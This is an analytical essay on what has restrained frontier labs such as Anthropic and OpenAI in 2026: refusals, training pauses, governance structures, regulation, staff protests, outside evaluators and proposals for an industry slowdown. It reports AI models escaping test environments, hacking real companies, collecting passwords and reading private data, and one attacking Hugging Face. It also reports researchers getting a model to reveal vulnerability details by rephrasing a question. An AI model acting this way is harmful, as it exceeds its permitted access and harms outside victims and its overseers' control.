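Anthropic couldn't know in March how far the blacklisting would spread, and it could have scared off every business that also sells to the military. That risk makes this refusal seem the most convincing of the group, even though the lost contract looks small next to the goodwill the company may have won among its staff and customers. However, the refusal concerned what a customer may do with a model, not how carefully the lab tests one.

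Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training a new advanced model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft, according to The Indian Express, which cites the prospectus. A month costs about $830 million in the same example. The motive was partly commercial, because a thief who copies a model's weights can run it without having paid for the training. The chips reserved for training could also serve customers during the delay, when Anthropic was paying extra for capacity at short notice, so a company that cared only about profit might well have made the same decision.

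Anthropic also suspended some cybersecurity tests and riskier training exercises. Four of its models had broken into real companies' systems during tests that lasted 10 to 34 hours, because someone had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. One model gained administrator access, collected passwords and read a person's private information.

OpenAI had a similar accident in July, when an agent built on two of its models left its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On August 7 OpenAI concluded that Astra, which it had not yet released, might have reached its "critical" threshold for hacking. Eleven days later it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still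 on hold. OpenAI had already paused staff access to another model, built for long tasks, after seeing failures that its tests had missed (*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, OpenAI, 2026).

OpenAI mentions "great cost and delays" but gives no total. Experts told Fortune (2026) that investigating the attack probably used $4 million to $15 million of computing. At its third-quarter rate, OpenAI takes in the higher amount in little more than three hours. The lasting expense is monitoring, which adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it covers.

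Liu (2026), in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones. Astra did come out in September. If the pause reduced OpenAI's sales, it may have done so in November, when GPT-6.2 disappointed users, but no public evidence connects the pause to their disappointment.

Liu also quotes online sceptics who called the pause marketing, or wondered whether labs would start citing safety to explain training runs that had gone badly. Outsiders can't easily tell whether safety is the real reason for a pause. But OpenAI's operating loss had just widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion in a quarter, and some investors were unhappy that it trailed Anthropic, so announcing a delay was unlikely to impress them. AFP's *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack*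 (2026) adds that OpenAI's own rules required stronger safeguards before it could continue work on Astra. So a written safety framework did slow a lab down, though only after one of its models had attacked another company.

| Decision | What the company gave up | Evidence | Commercial benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited release of Claude Mythos Preview | about two months of general sales | company announcements, described by others | publicity; chips were scarce anyway |
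| Refusal of Pentagon terms | a contract worth up to $200 million | press reports and a summary of the court order | goodwill |
| Later start of training at Anthropic | more than a month | prospectus, as reported in the press | protects the model from theft |
| OpenAI's training pause | two weeks, and longer for its largest run | OpenAI's own post | repairs its reputation after the attack |

### Who can overrule whom

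Unlike shareholders of most companies, Anthropic's public shareholders can't vote out directors who put caution ahead of profit. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders holds one special share with 50.1% of the vote on general matters. Everyone who bought shares in November splits the other 49.9%, so they can't outvote the founders even if they are unanimous.

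The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body, elects and removes a majority of Anthropic's board. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists four trustees, including Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman, and says a fifth seat is empty.

| Decision | Who has the last word |
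|---|---|
| Most seats on Anthropic's board | the Trust |
| The other seats, and shareholder proposals | the founders, through their special share |
| Dismissing Anthropic's chief executive | the board |
| Releasing a model | management, which the board supervises |
| Changing the Trust's powers | the founders and employees together, in Mowshowitz's reading |
| Seats on OpenAI's board | the OpenAI Foundation |

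If most of the founders can't agree, their share votes in the same proportions as the public's, so ordinary shareholders decide. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. After that, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover slower.

The Trust is weaker than it sounds. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that it has no authority over strategy or daily management. If the trustees thought a release was reckless, they would have to replace directors and hope that the new ones overruled or dismissed the chief executive, and the release could happen before they finished. Mowshowitz calls the Trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The Trust already existed when Anthropic dropped its binding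 safety promise in February.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose and the interests of people it affects. This status protects directors who choose caution but doesn't require them to choose it. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, so a person harmed by a model can't. Investors don't seem to mind the arrangement. In November, about half of the institutions that applied for shares got none, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026), although Axios had suggested in June that some investors might value the shares at a discount because of the company's status.

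The founders' own finances pull both ways. Each holds about 240 million shares, worth nearly $29 billion at the early December price, and has pledged to give away 80%. That would leave nearly $6 billion each, and the charities would also receive more if the share price rose. (A founder could give away 98% and keep a say over the controlling vote.)

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation kept about a quarter of the company and the power to appoint and remove its directors. A safety committee at the foundation can hold back a release. However, the two boards had nearly the same members at the time, so the foundation could overrule the company only if those members reversed their own decisions.

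An earlier version of this structure was tested in November 2023, when the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but the staff could leave and take the company's value with them. Many also had money at stake, since they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Anthropic's trustees would face the same difficulty if they tried to remove a popular chief executive.

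Control of the votes doesn't remove Anthropic's need to pay for computing. Amodei promised at the listing that "we will not bend to either business or political pressure". The voting structure makes it easier to keep that promise under pressure from shareholders than from suppliers and customers.

### Customers who want security

A business that gives an AI agent access to its files has good reason to care whether the agent behaves safely, and most large customers could leave quickly because they pay by the token. But customers do not appear to have punished labs for safety failures in the summer of 2026. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, and Anthropic began disclosing break-ins by its own models at the end of that month, yet in the same quarter OpenAI's revenue rose by about 50% and Anthropic's by 47%.

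Growth might have been faster without the incidents. But the victims were mostly outsiders, so a customer could reasonably have concluded that its own data was safe. The weakness of this restraint is that customers look after their own security, while the people a model might harm are usually outsiders.

Customers' security needs sometimes conflict with public safety. The complaints about Anthropic storing business data to look for misuse were one case. When the US government acted against Fable in June, dozens of security executives signed a letter defending the ability the government objected to, because they use such models to find holes in their own code.

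One customer that did raise an alarm was Amazon, which buys and sells Anthropic's models and owns part of the company. Its researchers found that they could get Fable to reveal information about software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question. According to media reports that Roytburg describes, Amazon took this to the White House. Some reports suggest that it told Anthropic first. Amazon also sells rival models, and the analyst David Linthicum thinks it will often see Anthropic as an enemy, so the episode is poor evidence that customers in general will police the labs.

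### Government orders, disclosure laws and lawsuits

The fastest restraint of the year came from the government. On June 12, three days after Fable 5 went on general sale, Anthropic said it was taking Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline because the Commerce Department had barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic presumably couldn't sort its users by nationality quickly enough to keep serving Americans. Fable was back on sale by September, when Anthropic updated it.

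Switching off a company's best product overnight puts far more pressure on it than any court fine. Linthicum expects the threat to have a "chilling effect" on research, and said OpenAI might now think twice before shipping its next model. That caution could be useful, but labs can only adjust their behaviour to a rule they can read, and Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of the security company Veracode, complained that nothing about the government's method was open or public. Anthropic said rival models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could produce the same information without any trick. If that's right, the order punished the lab whose flaw the White House happened to learn about, and other labs have as much reason to stay on good terms with the government as to test more thoroughly.

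The Pentagon dispute makes it harder to see the order as a safety measure. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, publicly celebrated the order as proof that cutting off Anthropic had been right. A lab that gets the same treatment for refusing a military contract as for releasing a flawed model learns little about safety.

Disclosure laws are more predictable and much milder. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state, and bars them from making misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic earns in less than seven minutes at its estimated October run rate. The law is valuable for what it makes public and for protecting employees who report dangers.

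The European Union's AI Act also requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. Its fines can reach 3% of the previous year's worldwide revenue, so the maximum penalty grows with the company. For Anthropic, the maximum would be about $138 million based on its 2025 revenue and roughly $1.6 billion based on the revenue analysts expect for 2026.

Lawsuits and investigations work more slowly. The state suits against OpenAI over ChatGPT have not produced a judgment, and they mostly concern harm to users, who can at least identify the product that hurt them. In October, the Federal Trade Commission formally demanded information from Anthropic about consumer protection, privacy and the safety of its products, according to The Indian Express. Anthropic told investors that the scrutiny could force it to change how it tests or releases models.

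Listing on the stock market adds another legal restraint, because Anthropic must now keep making statements to investors and is liable if they are misleading. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that the company has already had to warn shareholders that its public purpose might lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities. Because of that warning, a shareholder who later complains about a cautious delay will have trouble claiming surprise.

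### Staff who object

After the summer's break-ins, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to support a coordinated slowdown. In September Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and said the companies were "gambling with our lives." Randall (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, responded by estimating a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans in the next decade. Hubinger said the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

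Days after the resignation, Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. He had probably begun the 3,800-word essay before Coxon left, so the resignation may have affected its timing more than its content. The share sale went ahead in November. On the day of the sale, Coxon spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters, and safety advocates had already published an open letter against the listing, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*.

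Researchers are scarce and expensive, which should give them power, but their shares give them a reason to stay, especially now that many hold valuable shares they can't yet sell. A single resignation can inform the public, but changing a company's decision takes a large part of the workforce. Staff of a frontier lab have so far forced a reversal only once, at OpenAI in 2023, when they took the commercial side and brought back the chief executive whom a safety-minded board had dismissed.

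### What outside evaluators can see

Anthropic replaced its binding promise with regular risk reports, so the value of the new policy depends on whether those reports are accurate. METR, the group that ran the programming trials, has since checked one of them. On November 5, it estimated from internal data provided by Anthropic that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*). Most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

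The policy contains a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic told investors in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall pace, not on what it had observed from current models. No public evidence shows whether METR's work prompted the statement.

A reader of the August report alone would have underestimated the pace. METR could correct that estimate only because Anthropic gave it access. Readers of METR's assessment can't check the correction, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may be a fair reason, since competitors would want details of how a lab speeds up its research. But a company with something to hide would give the same reason, and readers can't tell which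 is the case.

An evaluator with a legal right of access could not lose it by publishing bad news, and a regulator could see the unredacted evidence without passing it to competitors. Even without these protections, the arrangement did better than self-reporting. Anthropic let METR publish a conclusion that contradicted Anthropic's own report while the company was selling shares, which a company determined to control the story would not have done.

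### Slowing down together

In the September essay, Amodei asked AI companies to slow the improvement of their strongest models. Altman agreed that development needed pacing, and Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, also backed the proposal. AI-related shares fell around the world the following Monday. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, doubted that investors needed to worry unless the companies also stopped training models, increasing their use of computing or planning to go public. According to Randall, Anthropic had signed $517 billion of computing commitments in the 11 months before the essay.

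In November, Amodei proposed a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would require frontier labs to assess risks, accept outside testing and host evaluators, and would let the government block dangerous training runs. A lab would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

The waiting period would delay a lab's research, but it needn't stop the lab from selling the new model in the meantime. The delay would still be a serious loss for a company that relies on AI to do its research. A lab that is three months ahead loses its whole lead if it alone waits 90 days. If every lab has to wait whenever it builds a much stronger model, the leader keeps more of its advantage, and no one gains by skipping the wait. The race model described earlier follows the same logic.

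Each company also has its own reason to want a common rule. Anthropic has warned investors that its precautions could make it slower than rivals without such limits. OpenAI has already borne the cost of pausing alone and would presumably like its competitors to bear a similar one. Musk's company is behind both and has the least to lose from a rule that mainly slows the leaders. Tech Trenches objects that a promise to stop only if everyone else verifiably stops never has to be kept, since someone will always refuse. That is a fair criticism of the promise, but it applies less to the proposed law, which would bind a lab whether or not it wanted to go first. Competitors who agreed among themselves to delay better products might also break antitrust law, so a government rule may be the only legal way to coordinate a delay.

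Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", accusing established companies of wanting rules that keep newcomers out. If evaluators and paperwork cost every developer $100 million a year, Anthropic would spend less than 0.2% of its expected 2026 revenue on them, while a startup with $50 million of sales would have to close.

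The labs could profit from a rule that made them all release new models less often, even if it affected no newcomers. Replacing its models every few months is Anthropic's largest expense. Under such a rule, each lab could sell its current model for longer and spread the cost of training over more sales. This makes it plausible that the labs would accept the rule, but it is also a reason to examine its details closely.

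Amodei's plan would apply to frontier labs, which answers part of the charge that they support regulation to hold back competitors. Its waiting period would fall hardest on whichever company is ahead. The charge would be more justified if the labs pushed to extend the rules to the cheap open-weight models that compete with them on price. If they supported a version that exempts small developers and still lets the government stop the labs' own training runs, that would be good evidence against the charge.

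### Slowing down as a business risk

On the day the September essay appeared, Fortune published an interview in which Altman called going public now "ill-advised". OpenAI had filed confidentially in June, but its listing was delayed until at least 2027. Altman presented this as a matter of safety, since pressure from new shareholders might make it harder for a company to slow down.

OpenAI's finances suggest a simpler explanation. A public prospectus would have shown that OpenAI was losing more than a dollar for every dollar of revenue, while a competitor was close to breaking even. Greg Brockman has since said that OpenAI could be ready to list by 2027, according to The Paypers, and the company has kept trying to raise $20 billion privately. If safety were the main obstacle, OpenAI would probably have named a safety condition it had to meet before listing, and it hasn't done so publicly.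 Both motives may well have played a part, but the financial one would have been enough by itself.

Hornstein's *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* reports that the calls to slow down also unsettled some of the labs' startup customers. A startup that builds a product on Claude or GPT often plans for the next model to be cheaper and to do what the current one can't. If that model comes six months late, the startup may run out of money first. It can also switch to a developer that hasn't promised to slow down, which gives the labs another reason to want the rule to cover everybody. Investors, however, bought Anthropic's shares two months after its chief executive called for a slowdown, and Hindustan Times reports that the success of the sale has put more pressure on OpenAI to list quickly.
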